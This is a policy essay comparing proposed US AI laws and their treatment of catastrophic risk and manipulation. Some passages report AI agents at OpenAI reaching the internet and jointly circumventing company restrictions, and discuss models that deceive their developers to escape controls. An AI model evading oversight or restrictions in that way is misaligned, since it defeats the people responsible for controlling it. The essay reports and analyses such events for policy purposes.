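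Very large developers would have to hire an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to check whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines "acceptable" to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That would be very hard to calculate, because an assessor would have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small and disputed chance of a pandemic, and two honest assessors could easily disagree.

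The department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. This would protect small companies if training became more expensive. But if better software let developers build dangerous models with less computing, as Dean Ball predicted when he criticised fixed thresholds in 2024, the department could not lower the thresholds to cover those models.

The emergency order is the bill's strongest power. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If the assessor found such a risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary.

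The secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting 45 days, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington. Defying an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

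So the government could act first and defend itself in court later. That suits a danger that might spread within days, especially if a company is about to publish an open-weight model that nobody could recall. But a secretary could also use the power against a company for political reasons. The time limits, the hearing and the duty to send each order to Congress would make that harder, but a 45-day suspension could still badly damage a company that had done nothing wrong.

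The bill's future depends partly on whether it overrides state law. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks, and Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as its targets. On November 19 Trahan outlined a version that would keep stronger state laws, but she hadn't published the text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Trahan's version would also require audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

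Obernolte hoped that an AI bill from the summer would pass before the new Congress begins on January 3, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Any bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse. The newspaper's description may fit an earlier draft that he and Trahan released in June.

### A duty of care in the Senate

The duty of care that Senate negotiators discussed in September 2026 is less detailed, since it would only require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators also wanted the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models, and that their draft would override state AI laws.

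What such a duty covers depends on how the law defines "harm". If the final text limited harm to catastrophes, the duty would probably leave manipulation out, as the state laws do. But a federal duty of care could include it. Office of Sen. Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes a separate proposal that would require AI developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users and regularly assess psychological, physical, financial and exploitative harms. A company would have to consider whether its companion app made users dependent, as well as whether its model could help someone carry out a poisoning.

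*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bipartisan bill within about a week, but the talks had produced no law by late November. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reported that a spokeswoman for the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, promised comprehensive legislation on AI's risks to national security, workers and consumers. A bill on consumer risks could cover manipulation, but Democrats haven't agreed on a text.

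Some House members would rather have the government examine models before release. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would give the National Security Agency 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to check whether a model has dangerous cyber capabilities or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it anyway if the agency missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

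### Anthropic's draft bill, step by step

Anthropic's draft also involves the Commerce Department, but the department would have to persuade a judge before it could stop a model. The company had shared the draft privately with members of Congress by early November 2026. The draft builds on a framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June. That framework covers developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

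In a hypothetical case, a company that meets these conditions plans to release a new model in March. An outside evaluator gives the model to scientists from fields close to virology. With its help, most of them write biological weapon plans that experts judge workable. The evaluator also finds that a patient user can get past the model's safeguards in an afternoon.

The evaluator first has to decide whether this is an "imminent enumerated risk". Biological weapons are on the list, but imminence is harder to judge because the scientists only wrote plans, and nobody knows of anyone who wants to carry them out. An evaluator who judges the danger serious but not imminent doesn't have to make the emergency report. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* notes that the AI company could pay its evaluator, as long as the payment didn't affect the evaluator's independence. Even an honest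 evaluator might hesitate to report a paying client in a doubtful case.

If the evaluator finds an imminent risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Officials would presumably want to see the test results, question the biologists and hear what the company proposes to fix. The company might then solve the problem by delaying the release for a month and improving its safeguards.

If the developer refuses, the department has to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model, because it can't issue an order itself. No other federal agency could suspend the model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

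The judge would then have to decide whether the danger was near-term and large enough to pass the draft's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The department could fairly easily argue that a biological attack might injure that many people, but it would have more trouble showing that the danger was near-term. The company's lawyers would point out that plans aren't weapons, that beginners in a laboratory had gained little from chatbots, and that nobody has yet carried out a biological attack with AI's help. The department would reply that the participants in this test already had laboratory skills and that if the judge waited for an attacker to appear, it would be too late.

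Suppose experts told the judge there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone would use the model within a year to kill 100,000 people. The expected toll would be 100 deaths, twice the number in the bill, but the judge could reasonably doubt that so unlikely an event was a near-term risk. Another judge might call the risk intolerable, and the bill's numbers wouldn't settle the disagreement.

If the department won, the judge could stop the release. If it lost, the company could release the model but would still have to publish safety plans and report incidents.

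Requiring a judge's approval protects companies from an impulsive or vindictive official better than the FRONTIER Act does. But it takes time, and judges have little experience assessing virology tests. Anthropic's framework suggested remedies including fast-tracked lawsuits and temporary restrictions that would end unless a court upheld them. It listed a court as one of several ways to limit the government's power and presented these options as open to debate.

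The threshold is high. Baker Botts observes that no incident recently disclosed by leading AI companies caused deaths or damage on that scale. The power could still be useful, because it is meant to prevent the first such incident. But courts would probably use it rarely, if ever, and the bill's everyday effect would come from its testing and reporting duties.

### Why manipulation is missing

If the same evaluator found that the model could shift voters' opinions by 20 points with false claims, the emergency procedure wouldn't begin, because manipulation isn't on Anthropic's list. It isn't on the lists in SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act either. The wording of these texts and American politics both suggest possible reasons for the omission.

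One reason some rules leave manipulation out is that legislators can count deaths and property damage more easily than other harms. Winning an election through deception may do enormous harm without injuring anyone or damaging property. Manipulation also tends to work gradually on many people, so it fits badly with SB 53's requirement of "a single incident". If chatbots contributed to 51 suicides over three years, the total would exceed the law's threshold, but each death would be a separate event.

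Fraud is the form of manipulation that comes closest to meeting SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers theft by false pretense if an AI system commits it without meaningful human supervision. If such a system stole $6,000 from each of 200,000 people, the loss would be $1.2 billion, but the state would still have to show that the thefts were one incident. A gang that used the same system to run fake romances would probably fall outside the definition even if it stole more, because people would be supervising the system.

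SB 53 mentions a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against the company that built it. Such deception might be part of an attempt to escape the company's controls, which legislators treat as a step towards catastrophe. The law has no equivalent provision for a model that deceives the public.

Anthropic's stated criteria are that a harm should be severe, difficult to reverse and plausibly enabled by frontier AI in the near term. Manipulation clearly meets the last, since models already outperform professional persuaders in text conversations. It is less clear that the harm is severe or difficult to reverse. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, most of the effect on opinions disappeared within months. But an act committed while the effect lasts, such as a vote or a suicide, can't be undone, so someone could apply the same criteria and put manipulation on the list.

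Free speech is another obstacle. A government that could block a model for being too persuasive might use that power against opinions it disliked. Reporting duties can also raise free speech problems. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because the law probably forced them to speak about controversial subjects.

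Still, the speech problem doesn't justify leaving manipulation out of every rule. A requirement to measure how much a model changes people's opinions, and to publish the result, would be more factual than a requirement to define disinformation and far less dangerous than a power to ban persuasive models. The First Amendment is therefore a better reason to keep manipulation out of an emergency order than out of safety testing.

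Politics probably explains much of the rest. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, supporters of a new California bill, SB 53, had a strong reason to keep it narrow. TechNet and other industry groups still opposed it unless legislators amended it, according to a California Assembly analysis. Adding a disputed concept such as manipulation would have given them another reason to object.

Regulating AI manipulation also divides the parties in Washington. Many Republicans see efforts against misinformation as censorship, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing references to misinformation from federal guidance on AI risk. Democrats may not want Trump's commerce secretary to decide which chatbots are manipulating voters. Almost nobody in either party wants to defend biological weapons, so a bill limited to them and similar dangers has a better chance of passing.

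The EU had fewer of these obstacles. Article 5 of the AI Act already bans some manipulative systems, and the Digital Services Act already makes the largest online platforms assess risks to elections. European law protects free expression but lets governments limit speech in more circumstances than the First Amendment does. Adding manipulation to a voluntary code was therefore a fairly small step. The code doesn't require companies to count victims or prove that anyone suffered significant harm when they assess the risk.

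American legislators have mostly addressed manipulation in other laws. California passed its first companion chatbot law in the same year as SB 53. The FRONTIER Act would preserve state laws that protect minors, along with generally applicable laws, so it shouldn't by itself override New York's list of banned features. Adults get much less protection under this arrangement. SB 53 doesn't require developers to test whether a model is unusually good at deceiving voters or making lonely adults dependent before they release it.

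### OpenAI drops persuasion, then returns to it

Companies have also changed their minds about whether to count manipulation among the most serious dangers. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and models acting on their own. OpenAI tested models for persuasion before release, and in 2024 rated GPT-4o's ability to persuade people in writing as a borderline "medium" risk.

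OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories when it revised the framework in April 2025. It planned to address persuasion through its rules for users, including a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. That was defensible, because investigators may learn more from a propagandist's conduct than from testing the model. But rules for users apply only after release, and a developer can't use them to control an open-weight model.

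The governance framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 includes harmful manipulation again, according to the Congressional Research Service. European rules are the most likely reason, because OpenAI signed the EU's code, which covers the same four risks, in summer 2025. Those rules may benefit Americans too, since a company that tests a model for Europe will often sell the same model in the United States.

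California would struggle to hold OpenAI to its commitments on manipulation under SB 53. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the law defines that framework as a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million if OpenAI skipped its biology tests. For skipped manipulation tests, the state would probably have to show under consumer protection law that the company had misled the public.

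## Are targeted rules better than broad regulation, a ban on development or no new law?

A safety law that leaves out manipulation can still be a good law if other laws cover it. Supporters of targeted rules accept having separate laws for separate risks, but their critics don't, for very different reasons. Some would regulate what people do with AI rather than the models themselves, while others want one broad law for every serious risk. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to stop the most advanced AI development. President Trump would mostly rely on existing law and companies' promises.

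For biological weapons, targeted rules for the largest developers are probably the best of these five approaches. They do very little about manipulation, which legislators can address more easily through rules on particular products.

### The argument for targeted rules

The fullest case for targeted rules comes from a company that would have to obey them. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, a post from October 2024, set out the argument, and the company's June 2026 framework turned it into proposals. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published with the framework, explained why he now wanted stronger rules. Taken together, the three documents rest on four premises:

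1. Some harms from advanced AI would be so severe and so hard to reverse that governments can't wait for them to happen.
2. Only a few companies can build the models that might cause these harms, because training takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. Officials can therefore find and inspect them.
3. The burden on a developer should match the danger of its model.
4. Simple rules are easier to follow than complicated ones, and easier to pass.

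If all four are true, a law should put duties on a few companies, cover a few extreme harms, and become stricter only when tests show that a model is dangerous. For example, every large developer might have to run a fairly cheap biology test on each new model. If the model helped people no more than a search engine does, the developer could release it without further delay. If the model helped them a lot, the developer would have to add filters and better protection against theft.

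The first premise fits biological weapons well, although the laboratory trials leave a lot of doubt about how much AI adds to the danger. The second premise is weaker than it looks, because training gets cheaper and people can copy an open-weight model for almost nothing. Anthropic itself expects that a threshold based on computing power may eventually need to be replaced by one based on what a model can do.

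The third premise depends on accurate tests and filters. When Anthropic blocked Fable 5 from answering questions about caterpillars, it mostly burdened people who posed no danger. No law required that block, but a developer that feared a large fine might choose an equally broad filter.

The fourth premise is partly political. In 2024 Anthropic warned that the effort to prevent catastrophes would suffer badly if people associated it with "burdensome or illogical rules". California's governor vetoed SB 1047 but signed its narrower successor, SB 53, which supports this warning.

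### From publishing tests to blocking models

In its 2024 post, Anthropic urged governments to act within 18 months, a period that ended in April 2026 without a federal law. It described the uplift from its models at the time as relatively small but growing rapidly. It wanted companies to publish their safety policies and test results, and governments to check the claims and reward good practice, though it was unsure how governments should do this. It didn't ask for governments to have the power to stop a release.

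By June 2026 Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model or reverse its release. He said that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have created useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Transparency rules, he said, would produce evidence that legislators could later use to write precise laws. He thought the time for those laws had come because the risks were now clearly present.

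His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed security specialists. His only claim about biology was that serious risks "may soon follow". The event that changed his mind therefore more directly supports a power to block models good at hacking than a power to block models good at virology.

Amodei compares the regulator he wants to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft before airlines can fly them. This helps explain why a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own product. But aircraft inspectors can draw on decades of crash investigations and agreed engineering standards, and there is no agreed standard for how much help with virology is too much. The comparison also arguably supports a broader law than the one he proposes, because the FAA can ground a plane for any serious safety defect, while his regulator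 could act on only four kinds of risk.

Under Anthropic's framework, an agency could act on any of four grounds:

- the developer hadn't completed or published the required reports and evaluations;
- the outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the model's safeguards.

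Only the last ground requires a judgement about the danger itself. An official could fine a company that skipped its biology evaluation, or block its further releases, without first proving that its model poses a biological risk. The draft bill that Anthropic later circulated in Congress would make it harder to stop a model, because a judge would have to find a near-term danger.

### Regulating uses instead of models

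In 2024 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if the law held motor makers responsible for bombs, they would either close down or make motors too weak to be useful. In 2023 Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, urged senators to write rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself.

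A rule about uses applies whatever the size of the model, which is a large advantage over Anthropic's proposal. A rule that bars AI companions from pleading with users who are leaving would cover an app built on a small open-weight model as well as one built on a frontier developer's model. Officials who already know a field, such as medicine or consumer fraud, could also enforce its rules.

Anthropic replied in 2024 that a general chatbot has no single use for a regulator to examine. The same product writes code, summarises documents and might help with a weapon, so it makes more sense to require safety measures in the underlying model. Ng's comparison is also incomplete, because a developer can train a model to refuse many requests for help with a weapon, whereas a manufacturer can't make a motor that stops turning inside a bomb.

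Anthropic's reply is convincing about biological weapons, because another law against a use that is already a crime wouldn't help officials find the user in time. It is less convincing about companion apps, which companies design and sell for an obvious purpose. Anthropic conceded that distinguishing between uses may make more sense when a business builds its own product on someone else's model, as many companion companies do.

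### One law for every serious risk

Supporters of a comprehensive law object to regulating only some of AI's harms. Alondra Nelson, who oversaw the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, has criticised what she sees in Washington as "a convergence around a narrow vision of AI regulation", by which she meant a focus on national security and the safety of the largest models, according to Puresource News. Her non-binding blueprint also covered discrimination, privacy and people's right to have a human reconsider an automated decision.

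The EU's AI Act is the leading example of the comprehensive approach. It bans a few practices, puts heavy duties on uses such as screening job applicants, and leaves most other systems with light duties or none. The Act can therefore address both manipulation and biological weapons, with different rules for each. It also covers serious injustices that fall far below a threshold of 50 deaths, such as faulty software rejecting a job applicant everywhere they apply.

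A broad law takes longer to write, and more industries have a reason to fight it. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that a technology's effects are hard to predict until it's too late to control them easily. A legislature that tries to predict every effect will get more of them wrong than one that focuses on a few.

A broad law can be hard to keep, as Colorado's experience shows. The state passed one in 2024, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. Governor Jared Polis signed a much lighter replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast. Europe's law has lasted longer, so Colorado doesn't prove that broad laws must fail. But American supporters would have to defend one against the federal government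 as well as the industry.

### Banning superintelligence

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. The bill would permanently ban the most powerful systems and pause other advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans before building an advanced model and get approval before releasing it.

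Sanders and Casar changed their description of superintelligence between those two dates. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Current models already match experts on many written tests, so an official might have applied that wording to products on sale. The later version, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human abilities across most fields. Both versions also include any system able to disempower humanity.

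The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. The bill is one of the few American proposals to cover something close to both manipulation and biological weapons development. But any chatbot can write a lie if a user asks for one, so the ban would need a much more exact definition of deception to avoid banning ordinary chatbots.

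Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate. The Tom's Guide article *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a dangerous system to be taken off the internet or disabled.

The best argument for a pause is that a check before release may come too late. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI reached the internet in July 2026 and worked together to get around the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. OpenAI hadn't sold those agents to anyone. If a model can do serious damage inside the company that trains it, a regulator who examines only finished products will miss the danger. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and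 Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed Sanders' bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

This argument is much stronger for loss of control than for manipulation or biological weapons. An attacker can't get help from an unreleased model unless someone steals it, and an unreleased chatbot can't pressure lonely customers. For those two harms, a power to block releases would achieve most of what a pause would, and developers could keep building models that help with medicine.

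The sponsors also note in their release that scientists have used AI to create new viruses, and they warn of weapons that could kill tens of millions of people. The viruses that American researchers reported in August attack bacteria, so they show progress in design but not a working weapon.

Even some AI safety campaigners have reservations about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that he preferred "a more measured approach". The day before the sponsors introduced the bill, Trump said of AI at the UN General Assembly, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

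Amodei's disagreement with Sanders is partly about timing. He writes that the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, "perhaps relatively soon", and that governments may then need harsher measures. He also complains that Congress can take several years to act. Together, these claims are a reason to write the harsher powers into law now and let an official activate them later. Amodei prefers to lay the foundations for a faster response, but he doesn't explain how Congress would act faster next time.

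### Existing law and companies' promises

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

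The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore hire different auditors, test for different things and both claim to have kept their word.

A defender of this approach can point out that the companies signed while Congress was still arguing. Officials can also revise a two-page agreement more easily than a statute if it turns out to cover the wrong risks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the accord should give people more confidence that each company's technology will work as intended, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. In June 2026 Trump also signed an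 executive order that lets developers voluntarily share models with officials before release, ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports.

Existing criminal and consumer law would still apply. If a company publicly promised an audit and never did one, a state might be able to sue it for misleading customers.

The accord's weakness is that a company can leave or reinterpret it when keeping to it becomes expensive. Casar told reporters that relying on promises based on a company's own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call. The signatories also seem to expect more than voluntary promises, since the accord acknowledges that its steps may eventually belong in law. The accord also leaves manipulation off its list of risks, and Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI didn't sign it.

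### Will the list miss the next danger?

Some of the best evidence against targeted rules comes from Amodei, who admits in a footnote that fixed lists have caused problems in Anthropic's own safety policies. He writes that requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. Such a list would be harder to correct in law, because a company can rewrite its policy in a few weeks but a legislature may need years.

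The lists of covered weapons already differ. The White House accord mentions chemical threats, and California's law covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic's June framework lists only biological weapons. A model that gave very effective help with nerve gas but none with biological weapons might therefore not count as dangerous under the framework's emergency powers.

Anthropic expects governments to adjust the list of risks over time, but its proposal doesn't clearly make anyone responsible for adding one. The yearly review it proposes concerns which developers the law covers. Legislators could let an agency add risks after public consultation, subject to court review. New York's attorney general has a similar power to add features to the list in the state's chatbot law.

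The laws set a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but they refer to the risk of such a disaster, so officials can act before anyone dies. Another complaint, that the threshold makes the government wait for a disaster, therefore rests on a misreading of the laws. The complaint is fairer about Anthropic's draft bill, which requires imminent danger. The June framework avoids that requirement by using broader grounds.

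Slow harms remain outside the list. When asked about deepfakes and child safety in 2024, Anthropic said its proposal covered only risks that existing regulation handled badly and that arose in the largest models. That is a reasonable limit for one bill, but it becomes a problem if legislators pass the bill and conclude that they have dealt with AI, or if the bill stops states from addressing other harms.

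### Would the rules suit the companies that wrote them?

Anthropic wrote a framework and circulated a bill, and Amodei says it intends to spend substantial money promoting its proposals. A company that already tests its models for the four listed risks would spend less to comply with a testing requirement than a competitor that doesn't. Anthropic also sells a chatbot to the public, so it benefits if the strictest rules leave out chatbots' effects on users.

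Other parts of the framework would work against Anthropic's interests. The thresholds exempt start-ups, so the rules wouldn't directly burden its smallest competitors. Anthropic also says that obeying a federal law shouldn't protect a developer from lawsuits under state law, which would leave the company open to claims like those families have brought against OpenAI. To prevent "evaluator shopping", in which companies hire the least demanding evaluator, it suggests that officials rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers. Random assignment would be worth adding to any bill, including Anthropic's own draft, under which a company could pay its evaluator.

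Rules for the largest American developers also don't cover people who download a model published abroad. Anthropic argued in 2024 that the law should apply the same tests to open-weight and closed models, and treat open ones more strictly only if the tests show greater risk. This is fair to developers, but it doesn't recover a model that thousands of people have copied. The other approaches have the same problem to different degrees. A ban would stop American companies while foreign ones continued, which is why Sanders and Casar want international agreements and export controls. A rule about uses at least allows the prosecution of someone who misuses a foreign model, if the police discover the misuse.

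The second half of Anthropic's framework deals with this problem more directly by recommending that society prepare for biological and cyber attacks "wherever the capability originates", with disease surveillance, stockpiles and stronger infrastructure. These take years to build, so work on them has to start before a crisis. Like checks on DNA orders, they would help regardless of which model an attacker had used.

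### Could a government misuse the power to block a model?

A government with the power to block dangerous models could also use it to punish a company whose owner had angered the president, or to favour a particular company. Puresource News reports that Trump expressed interest in discussing whether the government should acquire stakes in major AI companies. If the government owned part of one developer, it would have a financial reason to delay that developer's competitors.

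Anthropic proposes three protections. The agency might have to go to court for every remedy. It might be able to act only on the four listed grounds, not on its own estimate of risk. It would also have to treat equally capable models alike. These protections would make a purely political order harder to defend. But an official who wanted to delay a disfavoured company could still declare its evaluator unqualified, because that is a matter of judgement. Clear licensing standards for evaluators would remove much of that discretion.

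The FRONTIER Act relies more on the commerce secretary's own written finding, with a hearing afterwards. The Sanders and Casar bill would give a new department far more power than either, since every advanced model would need its approval and it could order some of them disabled. A short list of rules with review by a judge is therefore the better choice for anyone who worries mainly about political abuse, although it would slow action in an emergency.

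### The fight over state laws

Targeted federal rules would weaken other protections most if they overrode state laws and put little in their place. Industry's first attempt to override those laws failed. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast.

The Trump administration then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. The December 2025 executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge those laws also withheld some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. EPIC responded that the commission has no authority to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast.

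Companies have good reason to complain about conflicting rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, gives the example of states that require online services to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they can collect to do it. Keith reports that Schruers also warned that small businesses would bear the heaviest costs and might withdraw from some states. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that depends on CCIA's assumption that AI would be adopted faster as a result.

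An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who wants Congress to handle only catastrophic risks, said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Alan Butler, EPIC's president, would rather have Congress match the strongest state protections.

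Representative Lori Trahan's planned rewrite would keep stricter state laws, but it isn't always obvious which law is stricter. If one law requires a report within 72 hours and the other requires a yearly audit, a court may have to decide which protects people more. Companies would also still face some of the differing state laws they dislike.

The National Governors Association found a compromise that governors of both parties could accept. On November 22 it asked Congress to let the federal government oversee national and international risks, and to leave states free to govern how people use AI in areas the states already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Like Fiefia's plan, this would leave most rules on manipulation to the states.

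Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In 2024 it said that federal rules could be used to override state ones. In its 2026 framework, it opposes this unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and even then it would accept an override only on specific subjects, such as testing for catastrophic risks. That condition is sensible because a weak federal law that displaced state laws could leave people less protected than they are now.

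### What voters want

Polls show that Americans want more regulation, but they don't show which kind. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll at the November 2026 elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, though some of them were probably thinking about their electricity bills.

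The most direct evidence of public support for a ban is the Data for Progress poll in which 68% of likely voters backed the Sanders and Casar plan, though Common Dreams reported the poll two weeks before the sponsors introduced their bill. The poll shows that a ban on machines smarter than people sounds reasonable to many voters, but not that they would prefer it to a testing law or still support it if it delayed a new medicine.

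### Two cases under the five approaches

The approaches differ most clearly when applied to the same cases. In the first case, a scientist hides his location and uses an American chatbot to plan research on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Nobody can show that he wants a weapon. In the second, Marta, who is 34, has a companion app that tells her every night that it will be lonely without her, and she loses months of sleep.

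| Approach | The research account | The companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted rules for large developers | The developer must test for biological risk and show that its safeguards work, but the law doesn't decide whether this scientist may continue | No duty, because manipulation isn't on the list |
| Rules about uses | Probably lawful, because nobody can prove a hostile purpose | A rule against pleading with departing users would apply; New York's and California's main rules protect children |
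| Comprehensive law, as in the EU | The developer must assess and reduce biological risk | Illegal if the guilt appreciably impairs her decisions and is likely to cause significant harm |
| Sanders and Casar bill | He would lose access to any model that gives uplift to weapons design, and so would honest biologists | Probably no effect, unless claiming to be lonely counts as a banned ability to deceive |
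| Existing law and the accord | The company may close the account; a prosecutor would need proof of his purpose | A state could sue if the company misled its customers; the accord doesn't mention manipulation |

None of the approaches reliably reveals whether the bird flu researcher is dangerous. Targeted rules and the EU's code at least make the developer responsible for noticing that its model could help such a person and for limiting that help. The ban would do more to stop him, but it would also take the tool from thousands of scientists with legitimate purposes. Companies' promises might produce the same safeguards as a targeted law, but nobody could punish a company for dropping those safeguards.

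A targeted safety law wouldn't help Marta. The EU's ban could, but an authority would have to win a difficult argument about whether her decision was informed. Under a simple rule about farewells, her chat history would be enough to prove a violation. A state could pass such a rule for adults while Congress passed a law on testing AI for biological weapons risks, and the two wouldn't conflict in principle.

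A federal rule could override the state's, depending on how Congress drafted it. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would preserve state rules for businesses that deploy AI, but not new audit duties on developers. A company that trains its own model for a companion app is both a deployer and a developer. Its lawyers could accept the rule about farewells and still argue that the state may not require the company to hire an auditor to check that the app complies.
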